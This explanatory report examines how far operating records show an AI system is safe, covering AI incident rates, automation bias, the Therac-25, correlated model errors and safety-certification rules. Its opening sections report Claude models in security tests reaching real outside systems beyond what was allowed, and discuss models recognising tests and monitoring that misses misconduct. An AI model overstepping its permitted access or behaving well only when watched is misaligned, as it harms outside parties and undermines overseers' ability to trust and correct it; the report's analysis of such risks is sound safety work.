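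Two sets of incidents in 2026 show how much the setting affects AI behaviour. In a hacking exercise, Britain's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking used in Anthropic's general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%.

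Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own testing and training, and found no other case as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, so these incidents look extremely rare.

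These two rates are not directly comparable, because the models, tasks and criteria for an incident all differed. They do show how much a rate depends on which cases are counted. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system, so the low rate mainly reflects a lack of opportunity. The 21% comes from an exercise that asked for hacking with the usual safeguards off, so it is no basis for expecting one office task in five to end that way.

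An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set of internet-connected tests that included the fourth incident. The wider search could also have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses past experience as one part of a longer argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. To support the claim that severe misalignment has not gone unnoticed across a model's behaviour in general, it offers four kinds of evidence:

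- Experience with earlier Anthropic models makes such misalignment unlikely in the new ones.
- Experiments with training deliberately designed to produce misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that the new models actually received is somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- Anthropic's tests of the new models' alignment make it unlikely.

The record of earlier models supports the argument but is not enough on its own. It may not hold for a new version, since Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This would weaken several of these arguments, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test can pass every alignment test Anthropic gives it. The company separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain situations,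 and argues that the expected harm from it is low.

METR, the institute that measures time horizons, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan poses a low risk whatever its aims, so this reason does not depend on inferring those aims from its past behaviour.

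They were much less satisfied with the evidence about the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If monitoring often misses misconduct, a record with few incidents is poor evidence of good behaviour.

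The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

The argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities holds only until the models improve. In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time with extensive access to Anthropic's unpublished data. It covered a different danger, that AI might greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but it thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

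## How human checks and backup systems change the evidence

If a hospital uses an AI system for a year without harming a patient, that record reflects the combined performance of the model, the staff who read its answers, and any device that can block a dangerous one. The record stops being good evidence if the hospital removes a device or the staff check less carefully, even if the model and its inputs stay the same. Tests of a model alone, such as most triage studies, don't measure how often people would catch the model's errors or add their own.

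### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a software fault behind two of them. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault, but it had hurt nobody there.

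Those two overdoses happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986. The fault appeared when an operator entered a treatment and then corrected it within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the software did not register it, so the machine's settings no longer matched one another. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could not reproduce the fault until the clinic's physicist explained that the operator had to type quickly. AECL then measured a dose of 25,000 rads at the centre of the field.

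Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, later found the same fault in a Therac-20 used for teaching. Whenever a new class started, fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble disappeared for months. The students were triggering the bug by editing the settings in unusual ways, but the machine's independent protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. AECL did not duplicate all of these safeguards on the Therac-25 and relied more on software.

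The Therac-20's injury and breakdown records would both have misled a buyer. The software could produce a lethal combination of settings, but the injury record made it look safe. The breakdowns made the machine look unreliable, even though the blown fuses that Borger traced to the bug showed that the protection was working.

Even the Therac-25 had a good record at first, with some machines running since 1983, apparently without incident. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a course page that reproduces Leveson's list of causes, notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that AECL assumed it was safe because it was reliable. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for this number, and the analysis apparently considered only hardware failures.

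According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, after the accidents AECL assumed a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software fault and justified the figure by the software's past performance. AECL also had the code inspected. The inspection could not establish high confidence in two critical functions, so the company fitted interlocks for them that did not depend on the computer.

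### How much of the record belongs to the check

Let *e* be the chance that the model makes a dangerous error on a demand, and *m* the share of those errors that the check misses. If every missed error causes harm, then

harm rate = *e* × *m*

The table applies this to a pharmacist who checks the doses that an AI assistant recommends.

| Model's dangerous errors | Share the pharmacist catches | Harm rate |
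|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 60% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |

In the third row, the model makes half as many errors as in the first, but the harm rate is twice as high because the pharmacist trusts the model more. In the last row, a fivefold improvement in the model brings no benefit.

The formula also limits what a harm-free record can show about the model. By the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 demands without harm give a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the harm rate. The hospital has to divide this by *m*, the share of errors the pharmacist misses, to get a bound on the model's own error rate. That bound is 1 in 1,000 if the pharmacist catches 90% of errors, but only 1 in 100 if the pharmacist catches 99%. A harm-free record therefore reveals less about the model when the check is better. The Therac-20's circuits,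 for example, completely hid a lethal fault.

A hospital can recover some of this information by logging every correction. Suppose pharmacists corrected 27 dangerous doses in 30,000, and they catch 90% of such errors. The model would have made about 30 of these errors, or 1 in 1,000, and about three would have got through. The hospital cannot calculate the catch rate from the log, but it can estimate it by adding deliberately wrong doses to the queue and removing any that the pharmacists approve. If they catch 90 of 100 planted doses, the miss rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

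### Automation bias

How often people catch errors depends on how much they trust the answer they are checking. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem the system did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

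| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the last column is read as a catch rate, even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. A hospital that had assumed a 90% catch rate would see more than five times the harm it expected if it relied on these radiologists, and eight times if it relied on the inexperienced ones.

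Those multiples are probably too pessimistic for ordinary practice. The table doesn't include unaided readers, so some of the drop may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. The suggestions were also simulated, and 30% of the later ones were wrong, a high error rate for a product in clinical use.

Other studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size:

- *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, cites a meta-analysis of older decision-support systems in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely. If doctors would misjudge 20% of cases unaided, that would raise the figure to about 25%.
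- *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

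Showing the system's reasons does not reliably keep its errors from misleading the people who check it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered doctors' accuracy even when the doctors saw visual explanations.

Some studies have found little or no automation bias. Of 13 studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found it and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence that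 the doctors were not copying the chatbot, but it doesn't show how often they would have caught a wrong assessment.

A smooth record may lead people to catch a smaller share of errors, because each correct answer gives them a reason to check the next one less carefully. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect when they showed radiologists 10 correct suggestions first, but every radiologist saw them, so the study cannot show how much difference they made. Training can encourage the same trust. Instructors taught one therapist who operated a Therac-25 that it had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. She testified that on some days the machine reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions.

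### A trial of chatbots with members of the public

A person and a model together can also do worse than the model alone. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they thought relevant. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group relied on whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches.

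| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

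The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming at least one condition correctly. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care, and both tended to underestimate how serious the illness was.

The first three rows of the table show where the models' knowledge was lost. A model almost always named a relevant condition when the researchers gave it the full scenario, but participants often told it much less. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message left out necessary information in 16 of them. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16.

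Participants also had trouble picking out the relevant conditions from the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. In the participants' final lists, 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

The models were partly at fault. When two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In some conversations, a participant noticed a mistake and steered the chatbot away from it.

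Tests without people did not predict these results. The models usually scored far higher on medical exam questions about the same conditions than participants did when using them. When another model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real participants.

The trial also had an outage, and the researchers replaced the 98 people affected. They could find the silent failures only because doctors had written down the right answers beforehand.

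The participants were acting out written scenarios, and the researchers collected the data in 2024 with models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss, but people would still have to recognise and follow good advice. Companies would have to test the new models with people to find out whether they do.

Doctors have had similar trouble. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* cites two later trials in which AI helped doctors, but doctors with AI still did not automatically outperform the AI alone.

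The earlier formula assumes that a check can only remove errors. If people also spoil a share *w* of the model's correct answers, then

rate of wrong outcomes = (*e* × *m*) + ((1 − *e*) × *w*)

Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and its users fix 90% of the errors but also make 1% of the correct answers wrong. The final answer is then wrong 1.09% of the time, slightly more often than the model alone. If the model were wrong only once in 1,000 answers, users who fixed 90% of its errors would reduce the overall error rate only if they made fewer than about 1 in 1,100 correct answers wrong. As models improve, it gets harder for a human check to reduce the overall error rate.

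Human checks can still be worth keeping for an accurate model, because this total counts a lethal dose and a harmless delay equally.

### How people generalise from what they have seen

People also decide which tasks to give a model, often after watching it handle only a few. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this, using an online survey, in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then gave a new estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 kinds of task.

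Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate. When estimates did change, they followed a pattern that a small language model could learn. For instance, the small model predicted that a wrong chemistry answer would make people doubt the model they were judging on metabolism, but that a correct answer about a television comedy would not affect their view of its arithmetic.

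These are sensible inferences about a person, but models can succeed and fail in combinations that are rare in people. Meta's Llama 2 correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a basic sum wrong. It also kept track of players who swapped positions in a football match, but failed on an almost identically worded question. In both cases, people who had seen the model's correct answer became more confident that it would get the other question right.

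A more capable model can do more harm when users misjudge what it can do. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Users of the first model learn to give it only arithmetic, but users of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics and rely on it for the single-variable problems it gets wrong.

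Vafa and colleagues then estimated how well people's expectations matched the results of eight models. For users willing to rely on a model they thought more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 had the best match, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. For users who required 99% confidence, it had the worst, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca scored 0.392. That last gap is small and was estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions and the small language model's predictions of what people would expect. It is therefore weak evidence that better models mislead cautious users more, and the individual failures are more convincing.

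More experience does not necessarily correct the problem. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. Hospital staff could make the same mistake if they watched an assistant explain a rare drug interaction and assumed it could also convert milligrams to micrograms.

People can also become too pessimistic about a system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two studies in which errors on easy tasks lowered people's estimates of a system's accuracy more than errors on hard ones. Mistakes on easy tasks may not predict a model's performance on harder ones as well as they predict a human colleague's, so doctors who see a chatbot get a simple sum wrong might ignore its correct diagnosis of a difficult case.

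### Why a second model is a weaker backup than it seems

Since people are imperfect checkers, a hospital might have a second model check the first. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because some questions are hard for both. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, and each model gets half of those wrong and none of the rest. Each model then has an error rate of 5%. If their errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 0.25% of questions, but here both are wrong on a quarter of the hard ones, which is 2.5% of all questions.

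Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

One study tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims and found an average correlation of about 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time, and a second model that checks its answers is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, the checker would miss 5% of the first model's errors. With a correlation of 0.25, it would miss about 21%.

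The difference is much greater for rare errors. If each model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 answers and the errors are independent, both will be wrong once in a million answers. With the same correlation of 0.25, both will be wrong about once in 4,000. Nobody has shown that the correlation stays at 0.25 when errors are that rare, but even a far smaller one would make joint errors much more common than if they were independent, as it does with outages when two services tend to go down together.

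Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their text. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models accepted the same false claim almost as often (8.9% of the time against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activity, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from the same family.

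Larger panels have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective number of votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. People often disagreed about the correct answers, but that explained only a small part of the shortfall.

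Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No system that picks one of the models' answers can get those problems right. But 5.2% is only 17 problems, and some of them might have faulty answer keys, which would make every model appear wrong.

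When two models make different errors, their disagreement can alert someone, but models often make the same error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more correlated errors.

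Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models accept both claims, each has made an error. In their tests of text answers, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

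A backup that works in a different way from the model is likely to share fewer of its errors. A pharmacist who writes down a dose before seeing the model's answer cannot be swayed by it. A fixed limit on the dose, like the Therac-20's circuits, does not depend on anyone's judgement at the time, so it would stop a tenfold overdose that two models and a tired pharmacist had accepted. But it would let through a dose that was half what the patient needed. The limit also has to be separate from the system it guards. In *The Therac-25*, a review of the case 30 years on, Leveson (2017) warns that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them.

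## What safety certification accepts from service history

Makers of industrial controls, car electronics and aircraft equipment have long asked certifiers to accept past operation as evidence of safety, usually for existing components that were not developed to the relevant standard. The rules for such requests, which predate hosted AI services, allow service history as evidence for a stated use but require much more than a log without failures.

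### Rules in four industries

IEC 61508 has a route for components that are "proven in use". *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains that a supplier normally has to develop a component by the methods in the standard, but can offer extensive operating experience instead. Omron's *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* lists the main requirements. The supplier needs adequate failure data and a sufficient statistical basis for the failure rate it claims. If the new conditions of use differ from the old ones, the supplier also has to show by analysis and testing that undiscovered faults are unlikely enough. The 61508 Association's *Technical Guide Proven in Use* (2023) adds that the user needs at least a formal data collection system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones.

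An annex to the standard gives 30 million failure-free hours as the amount of operation needed for 95% confidence in a function in continuous use at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. Ladkin and Littlewood's figure is 3 million, because they use the lenient end of the SIL 2 band and the annex uses the strict end. Analog Devices suggests that the annex is stricter because a component is only one part of a safety function, so it should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) notes that the annex is guidance, so suppliers do not have to follow it.

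ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, uses the same formula but asks for only 70% confidence:

failure-free hours needed = ln(1 / (1 − confidence)) / permitted failures per hour

With a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, showing that a component meets the limit takes 30 million hours of failure-free operation for 95% confidence and 12 million for 70%. A component that fails at exactly the permitted rate has a 30% chance of running for 12 million hours without failing, and one that fails twice as often has a 9% chance. Under both standards, service history can replace evidence about how the supplier developed the component, but engineers still have to verify the complete system around it.

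In aviation, DO-178C lets an applicant offer product service history in place of some of the usual development evidence, if the certification authority agrees. The applicant has to show that the software was stable, that users reported problems reliably, and that the old operating environment is relevant to the new one. DO-178C sets no fixed number of hours. It also does not let applicants derive a failure rate from the level of rigour used to develop the software. Daniels and Tudor report that an industry committee has the task of writing further guidance on service history and on commercial and open-source software.

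When American nuclear plants buy an ordinary commercial part for a safety role, they can use the supplier's performance record as evidence, along with tests of the part, a survey of the supplier's quality controls, and inspections during manufacture. Here too, no fixed number of service hours is required. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1989 guidance allows plants to rely on the record alone only if the data come from across the industry and apply directly to the part's intended safety use, and if an audit confirms that the manufacturer controls changes to its design, materials and processes.

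### A claim of decades without failure

The commission later considered a claim of this kind. Between 2008 and 2010, Andy Loebl worked for the commission on a proposal by a US company and its partner to use existing software in new power reactors. The companies argued that the software was suitable because it had run for four or five decades without a failure. In a mailing-list message, *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, Loebl (2013) recalls being asked to find grounds in the literature for accepting or rejecting that argument.

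Loebl's notes, compiled from other people's work, give several reasons for doubt. Standards set very low failure rates for the strictest safety levels but provide no empirical way to show that they have been met. Software can also perform as specified and still cause an accident. The message does not give the commission's decision.

One copy running continuously for 50 years without a failure accumulates about 438,000 hours, which supports an upper bound of about 7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at 95% confidence, only SIL 1. If the software had to act once a year, 50 successes would support an upper bound of a 6% probability of failure per demand, also SIL 1. Many copies would make the record much stronger, but only if someone would have noticed every failure and the new reactors made the same demands on the software.

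### Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions

Assessors have told Ladkin that many developers simply "put in the numbers" from their operating records and declare their software good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood reply that this generally doesn't work, because the records rarely meet the conditions behind the formulas. There are five main ones:

- **Identical inputs.** The future use must present the same inputs, in the same proportions, as the recorded use.
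- **Constant failure probability.** The chance of failure must not drift over time.
- **Effectively stateless operation.** Nothing left over from one demand may affect the next.
- **Perfect failure detection.** The record must contain every failure, including any that another failure masked, and no false alarms.
- **No hidden confounders.** Nothing outside the log, such as the software's unsuspected dependence on GPS signals, may affect the result.

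Their example of the maintenance mode shows how a log kept in good faith can break the first condition. New equipment can accidentally trigger this mode, which stops the software doing its critical job. The maintainers know which inputs trigger it, but the engineer who wants to reuse the software may not. The maintainers leave maintenance sessions out of the log they hand over because those sessions have nothing to do with normal operation. A malicious insider who knew the inputs could also trigger the failure on purpose.

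Several conditions can fail together. *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) describes an invented temperature sensor that has run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, which is enough for SIL 1. Its maker then replaces some of the chips and sells it to a plant with extreme heat for a few hours every day. The sensor's software now crashes about once a fortnight, although SIL 1 allows roughly one dangerous failure in 11 years. The new chips raise more error conditions in the heat, and the space for logging them overflows. Earlier plants had shut down after any such heat, which restarted the software and cleared the log before it could overflow. Because the crash begins in the logging function, the sensor might not record it.

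According to Ladkin, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 would have accepted this sensor, because the standard's part on software requires only "sufficiently similar" use. Salako and colleagues say the standard requires identical conditions, which is stricter.

The requirement for stateless operation is less restrictive than it looks. A controller that reacts to a fast rise in temperature has to remember earlier readings, but engineers can treat the part that calculates the rise separately from the part that responds to it, which needs no memory. Emergency shutdown devices in nuclear plants can also qualify, because they reset completely after each use. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) reports that British regulations require statistical evaluation of such systems, and a textbook chapter, *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, says the method has worked well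 there.

The annex to IEC 61508 specifically recommends the statistical approach for operating systems, but Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, considers it close to infeasible for them. The Linux kernel, for example, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that it can use the contents to generate random numbers, which means that even a restart doesn't return it to a fixed state.

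### The conditions applied to a hosted chatbot

Suppose a company offers a hospital its general chatbot for recommending drug doses, and cites 100 million conversations in which nobody reported a lethal recommendation. The table compares that chatbot with a narrower tool the hospital could build on the same model.

| Condition | General hosted chatbot | Narrow dosing tool | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
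| Identical inputs | Fails, because few conversations concern doses | A form accepts only listed drugs and fixed patient details | New drugs, and rare combinations of illnesses |
| Constant failure probability | Fails, because the model, instructions and filters change | The hospital pins one version and tests each replacement | Server faults, and withdrawal of the version |
| Effectively stateless | Fails within a conversation, and across conversations if the chatbot has a memory | Each question starts a new session with no memory | Other customers' traffic can slightly alter the calculations |
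| Perfect detection | Fails, because users miss or don't report most errors | A pharmacist works out each dose separately and records the result | Errors that the pharmacist shares |
| No hidden confounders | Unknown | The log stores the version, settings and full input | Parts of the service that the customer cannot inspect |

The general chatbot fails at least four of the five conditions, so its 100 million conversations support no numerical claim about doses. The narrow tool comes much closer to meeting them, but it is in effect a different product, so the hospital would have to start a new record for it and count only checked doses.

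That record is still useful if the pharmacist misses some dangerous errors, as long as the hospital knows what share the pharmacist finds. If the share is 95%, 3,000 answers with no error found support a bound of 1 in 950 instead of 1 in 1,000. The company that hosts the general chatbot cannot make this correction because it doesn't know what share of dangerous errors its users report.

Hidden confounders are harder to deal with because nobody can list them all. One of Claude's faults in 2025, for example, depended on whether Anthropic's debugging tools were on, which a customer's log would not have shown. A contract can require the provider to disclose changes, but the provider can't disclose an influence it hasn't discovered.

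A bad service record has to meet the same conditions as a good one, so the general chatbot's error count does not give the narrow tool's failure rate either. But a few wrong doses from the narrow tool itself could rule that tool out.

### Whether the demands are impractical

Many engineers think hardly anyone can meet these conditions. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Ladkin, 2013) reports a general feeling among people working on the standard that the data demands are overwhelming, and that companies are unlikely to have good enough data even for SIL 2.

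Strict rules on history can also favour the wrong supplier. Later in the sensor story, the maker fixes the fault, analyses the software thoroughly and records another half a million hours without a failure. A customer then needs SIL 2, for which Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires at least 3 million hours. The maker asks for two or three more years, and the customer buys from a competitor that keeps far poorer logs but followed the development methods prescribed for SIL 2. The standard allows this because suppliers that follow those methods do not have to demonstrate their software's failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood call that an oddity and think such demonstrations should be routine.

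*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on the same standard, rejects outright the idea of accepting slightly different conditions of use in return for slightly lower confidence. Software contains many points at which a tiny change of input sends it down a different path, so a small change in use can produce a large change in behaviour.

That is right about inputs the software has never processed, but too strong as a general rule. If only the frequencies of the recorded kinds of input change, and the chance of failure on each kind stays the same, an assessor can put an upper limit on the new failure rate and relax the condition by a known amount. But the assessor cannot call two uses "similar" without saying which inputs have changed and by how much.

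Daniels and Tudor argue that the statistical model itself is usually wrong for software. They describe a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failing and then fail on the next leap day. They say the failure-free record would have made observers highly confident that the program was correct.

Ladkin answers that no valid model would have given that confidence, because the date is an input to the program and the record contains no leap day. Even without this objection, 35,040 failure-free hours support a bound of only about 9 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is more than eight times the SIL 1 limit. Most of Daniels and Tudor's other examples also break the conditions. In one, a counter overflows on the 65,536th run, which could not happen if the software reset itself for each run.

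Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, answer another objection, that statistics cannot apply to software because it is deterministic. They argue that deterministic behaviour can still be unpredictable. A program may fail every time it receives a certain input, but if nobody knows when that input will arrive, the failures come at unpredictable times.

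The two sides are closer than they sound. Daniels and Tudor accept that the model may suit a simple software interlock with no memory, and Ladkin agrees that nobody should take numbers from the annex without further work. The general chatbot's record would not qualify under either side's reasoning.

They differ more over what should replace a long record. Daniels and Tudor prefer formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software meets its specification. Tudor's company sells a tool for this, though their argument doesn't depend on it. They also point out that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was destroyed because software developed to DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, failed to implement its requirements. This is itself an argument from service history, though about a development process rather than a single product. Formal methods offer little help with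 a chatbot, because nobody can write the full specification that a proof would need.

### What newer rules require for AI

Rules written for AI put most of their weight on how developers build, test and monitor a system:

- **ISO/PAS 8800**, on AI in road vehicles, came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary kind of ISO document. It calls for a structured safety argument with evidence about the training data, the model, its testing and its monitoring in use.
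- **UL 4600**, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, requires a safety case. Developers also have to choose indicators that will show, once the product is in service, whether the claims in that case still hold. It sets no number of miles that a vehicle must drive.
- **European aviation guidance** on machine learning is at an earlier stage. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, issued the second version of its concept paper in March 2024 and proposed more formal specifications in November 2025. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and asks developers to justify their data, their training and the model's performance on new inputs. It excludes models that keep learning in service.
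- **US medical-device policy** addresses the problem of updates. Under guidance that the Food and Drug Administration finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can seek approval in advance for specified changes to an AI device, together with the tests that each change must pass. A draft from January 2025 adds recommendations on monitoring devices after sale.

None of these lets a developer offer a smooth operating record in place of the other evidence. The FDA's approach comes closest to suiting a service that changes often, because it settles before an update what the manufacturer must show. However, it is designed for changes the manufacturer can describe in advance, and a new general-purpose model may change in ways nobody planned.

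IEC 61508 is also about to change. Voting on the final text of Parts 1 and 7 of its third edition closed on 13 November 2026. Part 7 contains the annex on "proven in use", and Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists new wording, explanations and examples for it. Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* describes a clarified scope for AI in Part 1, with references to outside guidance. The draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, sorts AI software into classes and refers to separate ISO/IEC documents for the details.

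The new edition of IEC 61508 is unlikely to settle how much operating history an AI system needs. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), an article by the consultancy Gofore, notes that the edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms without going into detail. How much statistical testing such algorithms need is still unresolved.

### Operating data in a safety case

UL 4600's safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends a very similar argument, called a "dependability case", for all critical software. Developers state which properties they claim and what they assume about the system's environment, preferably with numbers. They support each claim with a combination of testing, analysis and evidence about the development process. If safety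 depends on people acting in a certain way, the case must include an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

This structure lets operating data support one modest claim instead of the whole conclusion. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work gives an example with two parts. A complex part does the normal work, and a very simple one puts the system into a safe state if the complex part fails dangerously. Let *P_A* be the chance that the complex part fails dangerously on a demand, *P_B* the chance that the simple part contains any fault at all, and *C* the chance that a common cause defeats both. Then a cautious estimate is

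probability of dangerous failure = *C* + (1 − *C*) × *P_A* × *P_B*

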